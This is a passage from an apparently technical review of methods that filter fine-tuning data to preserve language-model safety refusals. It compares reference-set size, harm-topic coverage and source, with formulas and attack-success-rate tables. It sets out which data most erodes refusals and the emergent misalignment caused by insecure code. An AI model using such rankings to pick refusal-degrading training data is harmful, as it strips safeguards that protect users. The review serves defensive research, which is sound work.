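|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient score | 10 | Safe replies to the same 10 requests |
| LARF | 100 | Refusals of the same 100 requests |
| DataShield | 100 | Refusals of the same 100 requests |
| Safety Optimal Transport (SOT) | 5,000 | 50 ordinary task examples |
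| SafeTulu filter | 43,469 | None |

He and colleagues consider 10 examples enough for the gradient score and report one comparison with a smaller set. Li and colleagues (LARF) and Zhang and colleagues (DataShield) did not vary the number of examples in their main experiments.

### The average as an estimate

A filter that averages its reference examples is estimating a direction from a sample. Suppose that each example's feature is $m$ plus noise, where $m$ is the direction that all such examples share and the noise is whatever is peculiar to one example. If the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length $T$, the noise in an average of $n$ examples has expected squared length $T/n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this noise is usually almost perpendicular to $m$. By Pythagoras, the average then has a length of about $\sqrt{|m|^2 + T/n}$, and its cosine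 similarity to $m$ is

$$\cos \approx \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{|m|^2 + T/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + T/(n|m|^2)}}.$$

More examples reduce the noise but do not correct a biased choice. If an unrepresentative source adds the same error $b$ to every example, the average contains all of $b$ however large $n$ becomes. When $b$ is perpendicular to $m$, the formula gains a fixed term:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + |b|^2/|m|^2 + T/(n|m|^2)}}.$$

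The table shows the results of both formulas for invented values, with a noise ratio $T/|m|^2$ of 20 and a bias as long as $m$. At that noise ratio, two reference examples typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05.

| Examples | Cosine without bias | Cosine with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With 5 or 10 examples, noise causes most of the error and the bias has little visible effect. With 100, the bias causes most of it. Biased examples never get above 0.71, however many are used, while 20 unbiased examples would reach that level. SafeTulu is large enough that sampling noise should be negligible, so any remaining error in its reference vectors comes from which answers they represent.

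The cosine also indicates how good the ranking will be. If the candidates' features vary equally in every direction, the cosine equals the correlation between the scores candidates receive and the scores they would receive using $m$. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the cosine is only a rough guide.

Reference examples are rarely independent. Ten requests about the same crime, or ten copies of one stock refusal, share some of their noise. If the noise in any two examples has a correlation of $\rho$, the noise in the average has expected squared length

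$$\frac{T}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, 100 examples are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and the cosine in the table falls from 0.91 to 0.56. He and colleagues suggest that taking all the harmful examples from one category makes the average less noisy. This would lower $T$ in the formula but might bias the average towards that category.

Pairing also reduces the number of examples a filter needs whenever requests add noise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each request contributes 10 units of noise, each response contributes 5, and the difference between compliance and refusal has a squared length of 1. When both sets use the same requests, the request noise cancels and the difference has 5 + 5 = 10 units of noise. With different requests, it has 15 + 15 = 30. Ten examples in each set then give a cosine of 0.71 with pairing and 0.50 without it, and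 the unpaired sets would need 30 examples each to reach 0.71.

### Five examples against ten

He and colleagues ranked candidates with 5 and with 10 harmful examples, using the two-sided gradient score with both stock and varied refusals. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after training on the top and bottom 100 candidates.

| Harmful examples | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.1% | 6.0% |
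| 10 | 54.8% | 6.5% |

Random Alpaca examples gave 13.0%, so the ranking based on 5 examples was little better than chance at finding the damaging data. The ranking based on 10 examples did far better. This is the most direct evidence that a reference set can be too small, but it comes from only one comparison of two sizes.

The paper does not name the dataset behind these figures. If it was Alpaca, the main experiment used nominally the same settings but gave 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100, each about two standard deviations from the figure in the table. The main results for Dolly fit the table better, at 53.3% for the top 100 and 17.5% for the bottom 100, with a random baseline of 8.2%.

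He and colleagues also give no standard deviations for this comparison. Elsewhere, the ASR for the top 100 under two-sided gradient scores has a standard deviation of 4 to 20 points across training runs. If each figure in the table came from one run, the gap of 38 points could be from 1.3 to more than 6 standard errors. Even repeated training runs would not show whether the gap is reliable, because another draw of 5 examples might have worked much better or worse.

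The noise formula predicts a smaller change than He and colleagues measured. Doubling the number of examples can raise the cosine by at most 41% (a factor of $\sqrt 2$), whatever the value of $T/|m|^2$. If the data was Alpaca, the excess over random selection rose tenfold, from about 4 points to 42. ASR may rise steeply once the selected data is damaging enough, so a modest improvement in the ranking could have a large effect. The 5 examples may also have been an unlucky draw. He and colleagues pair each harmful request with safe replies, so the safe set presumably shrank along with the harmful one, which may account for some of the change.

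The bottom of the ranking hardly changed. An inner-product score places the top and bottom candidates at opposite ends of one direction, so a noisier direction should normally weaken both ends. But it would be hard to see the bottom 100 get worse, because random data already has a fairly low ASR, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points on Alpaca. The first column is the relevant one for a developer who removes the top of the ranking.

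### The same 100 pairs with two kinds of feature

Li and colleagues ran the gradient score as a baseline and gave it the same 100 reference pairs as LARF to make the comparison fair. This is ten times as many requests as He and colleagues used. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked most dangerous.

| Data | Model | Random | Gradient score | LARF |
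|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama3-8B | 25.00% | 49.00% | 52.00% |
| Alpaca | Llama3.1-8B | 22.50% | 11.00% | 49.50% |
| Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.50% | 44.50% | 44.50% |
| Dolly | Llama3-8B | 55.25% | 74.50% | 79.25% |
| Dolly | Llama3.1-8B | 54.00% | 67.25% | 84.00% |
| Dolly | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.50% | 60.50% | 83.75% |

For Llama3.1 on Alpaca, the examples with the highest gradient scores did half as much damage as random ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model and data and found almost no difference (28.50% for the gradient score and 26.25% for random data). A hundred pairs are therefore not always enough for a useful gradient ranking, even though LARF produced a good one from the same pairs.

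Gradients may be noisier than activations. If $T/|m|^2$ were 200 for gradients and 20 for activations, 100 examples would give cosines of 0.58 for gradients and 0.91 for activations. Li and colleagues describe the gradient signal as noisy, especially for long outputs. Bias is equally possible. If the gradient score misses damage that comes from later tokens, as Zhang and colleagues argue, adding pairs would not help it detect that damage. Running both filters with 10, 100 and 1,000 pairs would help separate the two explanations. If noise is the problem, the gradient score should keep improving as the set grows.

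### One refusal against a batch of 64

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that a single safe example worked about as well as 64, which appears to contradict the case for larger sets. But their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), trains on all the data and changes the updates rather than filtering examples.

At each training step, SPF computes one gradient from a batch of the user's data and another from a harmful request paired with a refusal. If the inner product of the two is negative, the update would make the refusal less likely. SPF then arranges each block of the safety gradient as a matrix and finds its $k$ strongest directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U_k$. It removes those directions from the user's gradient $G_u$:

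$$G = G_u - U_k U_k^\top G_u.$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, SPF leaves the user's gradient alone.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared using one reference example with using 64. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five epochs on grade-school maths problems mixed with harmful examples. Some runs took the safety gradient from one of three general examples, such as a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. Another run averaged the gradients of 64 examples from several harm categories. They report nearly identical attack success rates for the two approaches in every category they tested.

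In the main results for this mixture, SPF with one safe example had an ASR of 0.0%, compared with 97.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison could therefore hardly show a benefit from a batch of 64, even if the larger batch gave a much more accurate direction. SPF with one example also brought the ASR to 0.0% after training on maths alone or code alone, but the team did not compare different numbers of safe examples on that harmless data.

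The paper attributes the result to the safety gradient being concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the 10 strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared magnitude, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient. The main directions of the safety gradient from one example also overlapped strongly with those from a full batch, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they span the same space.

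Length may explain part of the first finding. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix, such as $(p - e_y)h^\top$ in the output layer. The gradient of a short refusal can therefore span fewer directions than that of a long maths solution, regardless of their content.

The second finding concerns a set of directions, while a filter needs one direction with the right sign. Two gradients can span the same space and still be perpendicular as vectors. For example, the matrices

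$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

have columns that span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. SPF could remove the right plane using either matrix. A filter that ranked candidates by inner product would get unrelated scores from the two.

SPF has other advantages over a filter when examples are scarce. It recomputes the safety gradient at every step, so the reference keeps up with changes in the model, whereas the filters in the table above fix their reference vectors before training. It also uses only refusals, which tend to resemble one another more than compliant answers do. In the noise formula, one example reaches a cosine of 0.9 only if $T/|m|^2$ is below about 0.23. That seems more plausible for refusals than for the difference between refusals and varied harmful answers, although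 the paper does not measure it. The result therefore gives little support for a filter with a single reference pair.

### When a larger set does not help

Li and colleagues argue that a very large reference set can do harm. Their example is SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data. In their experiments, SEAL used a safe dataset of more than 100,000 examples. Training Llama3 on SEAL's top 1,000 Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 26.75% on DirectHarm4, almost the same as training on random data. They say the safe dataset is so large that it inevitably contains safety-degrading examples, and they blame the result on this.

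They did not rerun SEAL with a smaller or cleaner set, so the explanation is untested. SEAL did better than the gradient score in Zhang and colleagues' removal tests on Llama3.1. The attack success rate was 42.50% with SEAL and 52.00% with the gradient score on Alpaca, and 53.75% and 71.50% on Dolly.

A filter that averages its references would tolerate some kinds of contamination. If a share $q$ of the safe set has the same average feature as the harmful set, the contrast becomes

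$$f_{\text{harm}} - \big[(1-q)f_{\text{safe}} + q f_{\text{harm}}\big] = (1-q)(f_{\text{harm}} - f_{\text{safe}}).$$

The direction stays the same, so an inner-product ranking does not change. But contamination that differs from the harmful average would shift the direction, and collecting more examples from the same source would not remove that shift.

The results for SOT also suggest that the number of reference examples matters less than their content, since its 50 task examples reduced harmful responses far more than its 5,000 harmful examples did. However, the two sets play different roles in the method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of set size.

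Computing time is a weak reason to stop at 10 examples. Zhang and colleagues took 3.5 hours to compute the gradient score for 10,000 Alpaca examples on one graphics processor, or about 1.3 seconds each. If reference examples take equally long, 100 pairs add just over four minutes, so finding and checking good harmful answers is likely to be more work.

A developer can estimate how many are worth collecting before any fine-tuning. The method is to compute the difference between the two features in each reference pair, scale the differences to equal length, and find the average cosine similarity $r$ between pairs. Under the same assumptions as before, the average of $n$ differences has a cosine similarity to the shared direction of

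$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

About 17 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.9 when $r = 0.2$, and about 81 when $r = 0.05$. A high $r$ can also mean that all the pairs share the same bias, so the calculation can show when more pairs from one source will add little, but not whether the source is good.

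## Which harm topics the reference set covers

Harmful requests range from fraud and weapons to hate speech and invasions of privacy, and a small reference set can cover only some of them. He et al. drew their harmful examples from one category at a time, while LARF's 100 pairs cover 20 categories. If a model refuses all harmful requests in much the same way, references from one category should find most of the data that weakens refusals. But if refusals of fraud and of hate speech depend on partly separate features, a filter built on fraud examples could let through data that mainly weakens refusals of hate speech.

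### Illegal activities against hate speech

He et al. appear to have run the only comparison of harm topics for a filter of this kind. They sorted the 100 harmful requests in Pure-Bad by category and drew 10 at random from illegal activities and 10 from hate speech. They paired each set with stock and varied safe replies to the same requests, and ranked candidates by the two-sided gradient score. The table shows the mean attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench after training on each selection, with standard deviations over five training runs in brackets.

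| Reference topic | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Hate speech | 40.2% (12.2) | 11.1% (7.7) |

Training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave 13.0%, so the rankings for both topics put far more damaging data than average at the top. The top 100 from the hate-speech ranking did 26 points less damage than the top 100 from the illegal-activities ranking, a gap of more than four standard errors if the runs are independent. Five runs did not show that the bottom 100 from the hate-speech ranking were safer than random data, whereas the bottom 100 from the illegal-activities ranking probably were.

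All five runs use the same draw of 10 examples per topic. The experiment therefore shows that these two reference sets differ, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the topic.

The two reference sets also led to different kinds of data being selected. Of the top 100 Alpaca examples, 45 were requests for a list with the illegal-activities references, while 32 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions with the hate-speech references. The examples printed by He and colleagues suggest that the answers differed too. Several of those selected with the illegal-activities references have long numbered answers, such as five exercises to improve concentration. Those selected with the hate-speech references include a sum with the answer "8" and a request to name three planets.

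This could be due to the form of the reference answers as well as their topic. A compliant answer to a request for help with a crime is often a series of steps, while a compliant answer to a request for hate speech may be a single statement or a joke. The gradient score covers only the first 10 tokens of each response, so it would reflect how an answer opens. Rewriting the illegal-activities answers as continuous prose, with the requests unchanged, would help separate the effect of topic from that of form.

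Arithmetic examples can still be harmful, despite the weaker result for hate speech. He et al. also trained the model on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples with mathematical content and on 100 randomly chosen list examples. The attack success rate was 56.3% for mathematics and 39.4% for lists. On average, the random mathematics examples did more damage than the hate-speech selection, which was about one-third mathematics.

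The choice of harm topic matters for a removal filter because lists and arithmetic can both weaken refusals. A developer who used only the illegal-activities references might remove many lists but keep much of the arithmetic. He and colleagues did not try a reference set that combined the two topics or report how many examples the two selections shared.

### What an overall ASR hides

AdvBench contains several categories of harmful requests, and He and colleagues conclude that references from one category are already effective across them. But they report only the overall attack success rate (ASR), an average weighted by the number of requests in each category, which could be the same even if the rates for individual categories were very different.

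In this invented example, 80% of the test requests concern crimes and 20% concern hate speech. Both patterns in this table give the overall figures that He and colleagues measured.

| Pattern | Reference topic | ASR on crimes | ASR on hate speech | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | Illegal activities | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Full transfer | Hate speech | 40.2% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
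| Little transfer | Illegal activities | 80.0% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Little transfer | Hate speech | 30.0% | 81.0% | 40.2% |

In the first pattern, the illegal-activities references are better at finding data that damages every kind of refusal. In the second, each reference set is better at finding data that damages refusals on its own topic, and the illegal-activities set has a higher total only because more of the test is about crime.

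The overall figures suggest that the data selected with the hate-speech references probably damages other refusals too. Random data gave an ASR of 13.0%, and the hate-speech selection added about 27 points. If random data damages every category equally and the extra damage affected only hate-speech requests, it could raise their ASR by at most 87 points, from 13% to 100%. Hate speech would then have to make up at least 31% of AdvBench, or about 163 of its 520 requests, which seems unlikely for a benchmark with several categories.

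The same calculation for illegal activities gives a minimum share of about 61%. This share is more plausible because three of the five test requests that He and colleagues print ask for help with identity theft, card fraud or terrorism, so the higher ASR is weaker evidence of transfer than the lower one. After training on the illegal-activities selection, the model also complied with the printed request about cyberbullying, but one answer is little evidence of the overall rate.

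No filter study appears to have both varied the topic of its reference examples and reported the attack success rate for each category of test request. Reddy and colleagues list a related limitation of SafeTulu: they tested only general safety and did not report separate results for specific harms.

### One signal or several

The algebra of pairing gives a way to state the two possibilities. For harm category $c$, write the difference between the average compliant answer and the average refusal as

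$$f_{\text{harm}}^{(c)} - f_{\text{safe}}^{(c)} = d + s_c,$$

where $d$ is common to all categories and $s_c$ is specific to one. Pairing cancels the topic of the request, but a compliant answer about counterfeiting still contains material about counterfeiting, and a short refusal contains little of it. Some of the topic therefore survives in $s_c$.

If the specific parts all have length $|s|$ and are perpendicular to $d$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories is

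$$\frac{|d|^2}{|d|^2 + |s|^2}.$$

When $|s|$ is a third of $|d|$, the similarity is 0.90 and the choice of topic hardly matters. The similarity falls to 0.50 when the two are equal, and to 0.10 when $|s|$ is three times $|d|$, where each category needs its own references.

Noise alone could make two small reference sets choose quite different data, so the different selections in He and colleagues' experiment do not show which case is closer to the truth. At the invented noise level used earlier, the average of a set of 10 would have a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the true direction. Two such averages would have a similarity of only about 0.33 to each other, even if $s_c$ were zero.

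DataShield's results suggest that different harm categories share a large part of their compliance direction. DataShield derived its direction from several kinds of harmful requests, and the direction separated compliant answers from refusals even when the requests were harmless. This shows that a common direction exists, but not how much each category adds to it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested categories more directly with Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), which takes its safety gradient from a harmful request paired with a refusal. They took most of the requests from an existing collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and used Llama-2-7B-Chat to generate the refusals. The pairs covered 11 categories:

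- illegal activity
- child abuse
- hate, harassment and violence
- malware
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud
- adult content
- political content
- privacy violation
- tailored advice

The team also included three pairs with no particular topic, such as a refusal to explain how to cause damage. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math data mixed with 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate by category.

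A refusal from one harm category usually brought the attack success rate for that category close to zero, but it did not always protect fully against other categories. The general refusals worked across all the categories tested, about as well as an average over 64 varied examples.

This pattern suggests that refusals have a shared part and a part specific to their topic. Their wording may explain why. The refusal for illegal activity mentions counterfeiting and recommends lawful methods, so its gradient partly reflects those words. A general refusal has little topical content, so more of its gradient reflects the act of refusing. But each category had only one example, so a poor result could reflect that example rather than the category. Several refusals per category would be needed to tell which.

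SPF also differs from a filter, so its result may not fully apply to filters. It uses no harmful answers, and topics probably differ most in those answers. A developer can write a refusal that mentions no topic, but a compliant answer to "How can I cause damage?" has to describe a particular kind of damage. The harmful half of a reference set may therefore need to cover many topics, even if one general refusal is enough for SPF. The training mixture also contained openly harmful examples, and harmless-looking data might damage refusals more evenly across topics.

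### A test with insecure code

Reddy and colleagues studied a more distant kind of transfer. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients could link the code to those answers.

The harmful references came from two models that others had already trained on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each model answered questions unrelated to code, and the answers that a language-model judge found clearly misaligned became the references. The candidates were 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, each scored by its average gradient similarity to the references.

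The metric was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two no better than chance.

| Model that supplied the gradients | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on insecure code | 0.552 | 0.431 |
| After training on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.865 |

The score separated insecure from secure code well in the misaligned Mistral model and weakly in the misaligned Qwen model. Before the models were trained on insecure code, it barely separated the two. With this many examples, chance should move an AUC only about half a percentage point from 0.5, so the differences before training were real in both models. But in Mistral the difference was in the wrong direction, with secure code scoring slightly higher.

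Filters normally compute their features before fine-tuning, when the model is still aligned. In this experiment, a filter that used general harmful answers as references would have missed most of the insecure code, even though training on such code can cause general harm. The direction shared by insecure code and general harmful answers seems to develop during training, so a filter cannot detect it beforehand. Filters may therefore need separate reference examples for insecure code.

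It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary instruction data. Reddy and colleagues used a one-sided score, which paired refusals might have improved. They also describe the link between insecure code and unrelated harms as more indirect than the link SafeTulu relies on. SafeTulu's filter improved safety even though its gradients came from a model that had not been misaligned.

A filter study could measure transfer between categories without fine-tuning by computing $d + s_c$ for each category and comparing the directions. A stronger test would leave one category out of the reference set, filter the data, train the model and measure the ASR on the missing category. Repeating this for each category would show which ones the filter handles poorly when the reference set omits them. The test sets would have to be large, because with 50 requests in a category and an ASR of 30%, the standard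 error from sampling alone is about 6.5 percentage points.

### How the filter combines several harms

Once a reference set covers several harms, the filter needs a rule for turning many similarities into one score. He and colleagues' two-sided score uses the mean. With inner products, comparing a candidate with the mean of $n$ reference vectors $r_i$ is the same as averaging the separate comparisons:

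$$\Big\langle f(z), \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\Big\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \langle f(z), r_i\rangle.$$

A nearest-example rule takes the largest similarity instead, $\max_i \text{sim}(f(z), r_i)$. A candidate then scores highly if it closely resembles any one reference example.

Suppose two harms have perpendicular reference vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71). Candidate A resembles only one harm, while candidate B resembles both, but less closely. The table gives each candidate's cosine similarity to each harm and its score under the two rules.

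| Candidate | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Score against mean | Score against nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.42 | **0.60** |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.64** | 0.45 |

The mean ranks B as more dangerous, while the nearest-example rule ranks A higher. The better ranking depends on the developer's goal. Removing B should lower the average ASR more, because B has the larger total effect on the two harms. But A has the larger effect on a single harm, so removing it does more to prevent a serious weakness in one category.

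Adding harm categories to the reference set makes the mean less sensitive to data that affects only one of them. With 20 perpendicular harms, a candidate with a similarity of 0.60 to one harm and 0 to the rest scores only 0.13 against the mean. A candidate with a similarity of just over 0.03 to each of the 20 would rank higher.

Unequal numbers of references per harm have a similar effect. If nine references concern the first harm and one concerns the second, a candidate that resembles only the second harm, with a similarity of 0.60, scores 0.07 against the mean of all ten. LARF avoids this imbalance by taking five requests from each category, but it still averages them all.

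The nearest-example rule, however, is sensitive to noise because it takes a maximum, which favors comparisons with large positive noise. Averaging tends to cancel noise. If the noise in each comparison is independent and normally distributed, the largest of 10 noise terms is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2. One badly labelled reference example could also cause the filter to flag many harmless candidates.

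The activation score from He and colleagues selects the closest candidates to each harmful reference example separately, so every example contributes some of the selections. With a plain maximum, a few reference examples could account for most of the highest scores.

SafeTulu's filter takes a middle course. It groups the harmful references into clusters, averages each cluster and compares every candidate with the cluster averages. With one cluster this is the mean rule, and with one cluster per example it is the nearest-example rule. To save space, Reddy and colleagues compress each layer's gradient into a product of two short vectors, $u_\ell v_\ell^\top$. The score of candidate $x$ for cluster $c$ is then

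$$\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t\in c}\sum_\ell (u_\ell^x\cdot u_\ell^t)(v_\ell^x\cdot v_\ell^t),$$

where $t$ runs over the reference examples in the cluster and $\ell$ over the layers. The filter assigns each candidate to the cluster with the highest score.

Clustering keeps harms separate only if the gradients group by harm. They might instead group by length, format or opening words, and a rare harm could then still end up in a larger cluster. SafeTulu got better results than the two-sided baseline, but its filter also used no refusals, so those results don't show whether clustering helps.

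Reddy and colleagues suggest a more targeted use of the same data. Because their reference examples have harm labels, a developer could find the nearest reference example to each candidate and remove only the candidates whose neighbour has a particular label. The developer of a medical assistant, for example, might choose "Endangering Public Health." Reddy and colleagues have not tested this. If most of the signal is common to all harms, a candidate's similarities to different categories will be almost equal, and the label of its nearest neighbour will be close to arbitrary. Training on two datasets, each filtered using a different label, and measuring the ASR by category would show whether the labels are useful.

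### Whether one category gives a cleaner average

He and colleagues conjecture that a single category gives a less noisy and more informative average, but they did not test a mixed set, so this remains open. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who computed the gradient score from 100 pairs in 20 categories. The data it selected did more damage than random data in five of six combinations of model and dataset. But their models, number of pairs and judge all differed from those of He and colleagues.

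The model of shared and specific parts shows when the conjecture could hold. Suppose $|d|$ and $|s|$ are equal, and each example adds noise with the ratio of 20 used earlier. The table gives the cosine similarity between the average contrast and a category's true direction, both for references from one category and for references spread evenly over 10.

| Reference set | Category in the one-topic set | Any other category |
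|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, one category | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 10 examples, ten categories | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 examples, one category | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 100 examples, ten categories | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The single category gives a better direction for its own harm and a worse one for the others. Under these assumptions, examples from that category would have to be about a quarter as noisy as usual for 10 of them to match the mixed set on other harms. The advantage of mixing also grows with the size of the set, because more examples reduce the noise but not the part specific to a single category. If $|s|$ is much smaller than $|d|$, the two sets perform almost equally well.

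The conjecture therefore makes the most sense when a developer has very few examples and cares mainly about one harm, or when the test concentrates on that harm. Relying on one category is also risky, since the two choices performed so differently in He and colleagues' own results.

Evidence on training data suggests that the reference set should cover more harm topics. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with safety examples, which they had labelled by harm category using a language model. They compared random samples of the safety examples, balanced samples with equal numbers from each category, and balanced samples containing only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful requests, some of them rewritten as attacks. The ranges are the paper's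 confidence intervals.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
| 350 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 | 9.8% ± 1.0 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
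| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

Balancing the examples across categories lowered the average ASR at six of the seven sample sizes, but the difference was larger than its combined uncertainty only at 150 examples, and then barely. These figures support a weaker claim than Pham and colleagues' conclusion that diversity across categories is crucial. Using only refusals made a clearer difference when the samples were small. However, the SALAD-Bench results do not include a random sample of refusals alone, so the last column combines the effects of balance and of refusing. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues added 50 randomly chosen safety examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers more than the other types did, which supports using refusals but does not measure the effect of balance.

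Another version of the paper, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adds tests on four more models with 50 and 100 safety examples. Balanced refusals gave lower average harm scores than random safety examples in all eight comparisons. These tests also changed the balance and the type of response at the same time.

None of this evidence compares a reference set drawn from one harm category with a set drawn from many. A random sample of 150 examples from a varied collection already covers many kinds of harm, so balancing the categories changes little. A set drawn entirely from illegal activities would be much narrower, and the small gain from balancing does not show how much worse a filter would perform with it.

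The safety examples also serve a different purpose from reference examples. Pham and colleagues train the model directly on refusals, so it gets no refusal training for a category the examples leave out. A filter uses its references only to choose which other data to remove, so a missing category matters only if the remaining references fail to identify data that damages the model's safety in that category. The training results give a reason to try mixed reference sets, but they do not refute He and colleagues' conjecture about small ones.

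## Where the reference examples come from

A filter's score depends on the writing habits of the person or model that wrote the reference answers, as well as on how harmful those answers are. No filter study appears to have kept the requests fixed and changed only who wrote the answers. The evidence on sources therefore comes from experiments that also changed other things, and from how the score is calculated.

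### What each source adds to the score

The table lists five sources. Most entries in the last two columns are inferences from how each source is made.

| Source | Used by | Style it can bring in | Likely labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers (Pure-Bad) | He and colleagues, DataShield | Conversational phrasing and the testers' favourite topics | Answers that play along but give no real help |
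| Preference data with safe and unsafe answers (PKU-SafeRLHF) | SafeTulu filter | Habits of the models whose answers the dataset compares | "Safe" answers that do not refuse, or harmless ones marked unsafe |
| Completions from an uncensored model | LARF | One model's openings and layout | Evasive answers counted as compliance |
| Refusals from an aligned model | He and colleagues | That model's stock apology | Replies that decline and then help |
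| The trained model's own bad answers | Test with insecure code | Little that is foreign to the model | Mistakes by the judge that picked them |

The earlier sum of parts can include the writer. If $a(w)$ is the part of a feature that comes from writer $w$, the contrast between harmful answers and refusals gains a term:

$$f_{\text{harm}} - f_{\text{safe}} = (\bar r_{\text{harm}} - \bar r_{\text{safe}}) + (\bar a_{\text{harm}} - \bar a_{\text{safe}}) + \dots$$

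This term cancels only if the same writers produced both the safe and the harmful answers. Using the same requests on both sides does not cancel it, and adding more examples from the same writers does not shrink it. Preference data can come close to meeting the condition, since one pool of models may supply both kinds of answer. The term is more likely to affect LARF's references, because Li and colleagues took the harmful completions from an uncensored model, which is unlikely to have written the refusals as well.

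With an inner-product score, the extra term has little effect on the ranking if one writer produced all the candidates, because it shifts every score by about the same amount. It matters more for a mixture such as Tulu 3, where it could move a whole collection up or down the ranking. The SafeTulu filter removed 7.9% of one maths collection and 54.2% of a small group of hard-coded examples. The extra term could explain this difference, but so could differences in topic and format.

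Most of the stock refusals in He and colleagues' safe set open with "I cannot fulfill your request." Under the formula for the first response token, a candidate whose answer also begins with "I" usually gets a lower danger score, even if the answer is not a refusal but, for example, a cover letter. If the refusals opened with "Sorry" instead, the filter would favour different candidates.

Labelling errors instead shrink the two-sided contrast without changing its direction, as with the contaminated safe set considered earlier, provided the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of their kind. Noise is then larger relative to the contrast. If a share $q_h$ of the harmful set consists of refusals and a share $q_s$ of the safe set consists of compliant answers, the contrast's length is multiplied by $1 - q_h - q_s$. With 20% errors in each set, 100 pairs are about as useful as $100 \times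 0.6^2 = 36$ clean ones, ignoring the extra scatter that the errors add.

A one-sided score is more vulnerable to mislabeled examples. In the earlier invented example, the harmful average was (3, 1) and the refusal average was (3, −1), where the first coordinate represented everything the two sets shared. If 20% of the harmful set were refusals, its average would be (3, 0.6). The shared coordinate would stay the same, but the second coordinate, which represents compliance, would fall by 40%. A larger set with the same error rate would not fix this.

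### Labelling errors in two safety datasets

Published safety data contains such errors. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from its candidate data in which a request about slipping an insect into someone's food is paired with a "safe" response that does not refuse. The response talks about a friend who enjoys eating bugs and asks how to give him a new kind.

DataRx shares its lead authors with DataShield, but it chooses safety examples to add to fine-tuning data instead of harmful ones to remove. Its references are 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers from the Circuit Breaker dataset, spread evenly over 20 harm categories. For each request and response, DataRx computes LARF's score with the sign reversed, so refusals score high, and averages it over all the model's layers. It then subtracts the score of the model's own response from the score of the dataset's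 response. A large difference means the dataset contains a refusal where the model would not have given one. The insect example scored −0.27 because the model had refused.

Zhang and colleagues drew safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, such as maths and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the tasks and three benchmarks, with Aegis first and BeaverTails second.

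| Safety examples added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| Random | 7.50% / 59.23% | 13.77% / 50.08% | 37.77% / 88.31% |
| Refusals only, balanced by harm category | 6.04% / 27.89% | 5.65% / 22.65% | 32.90% / 71.72% |
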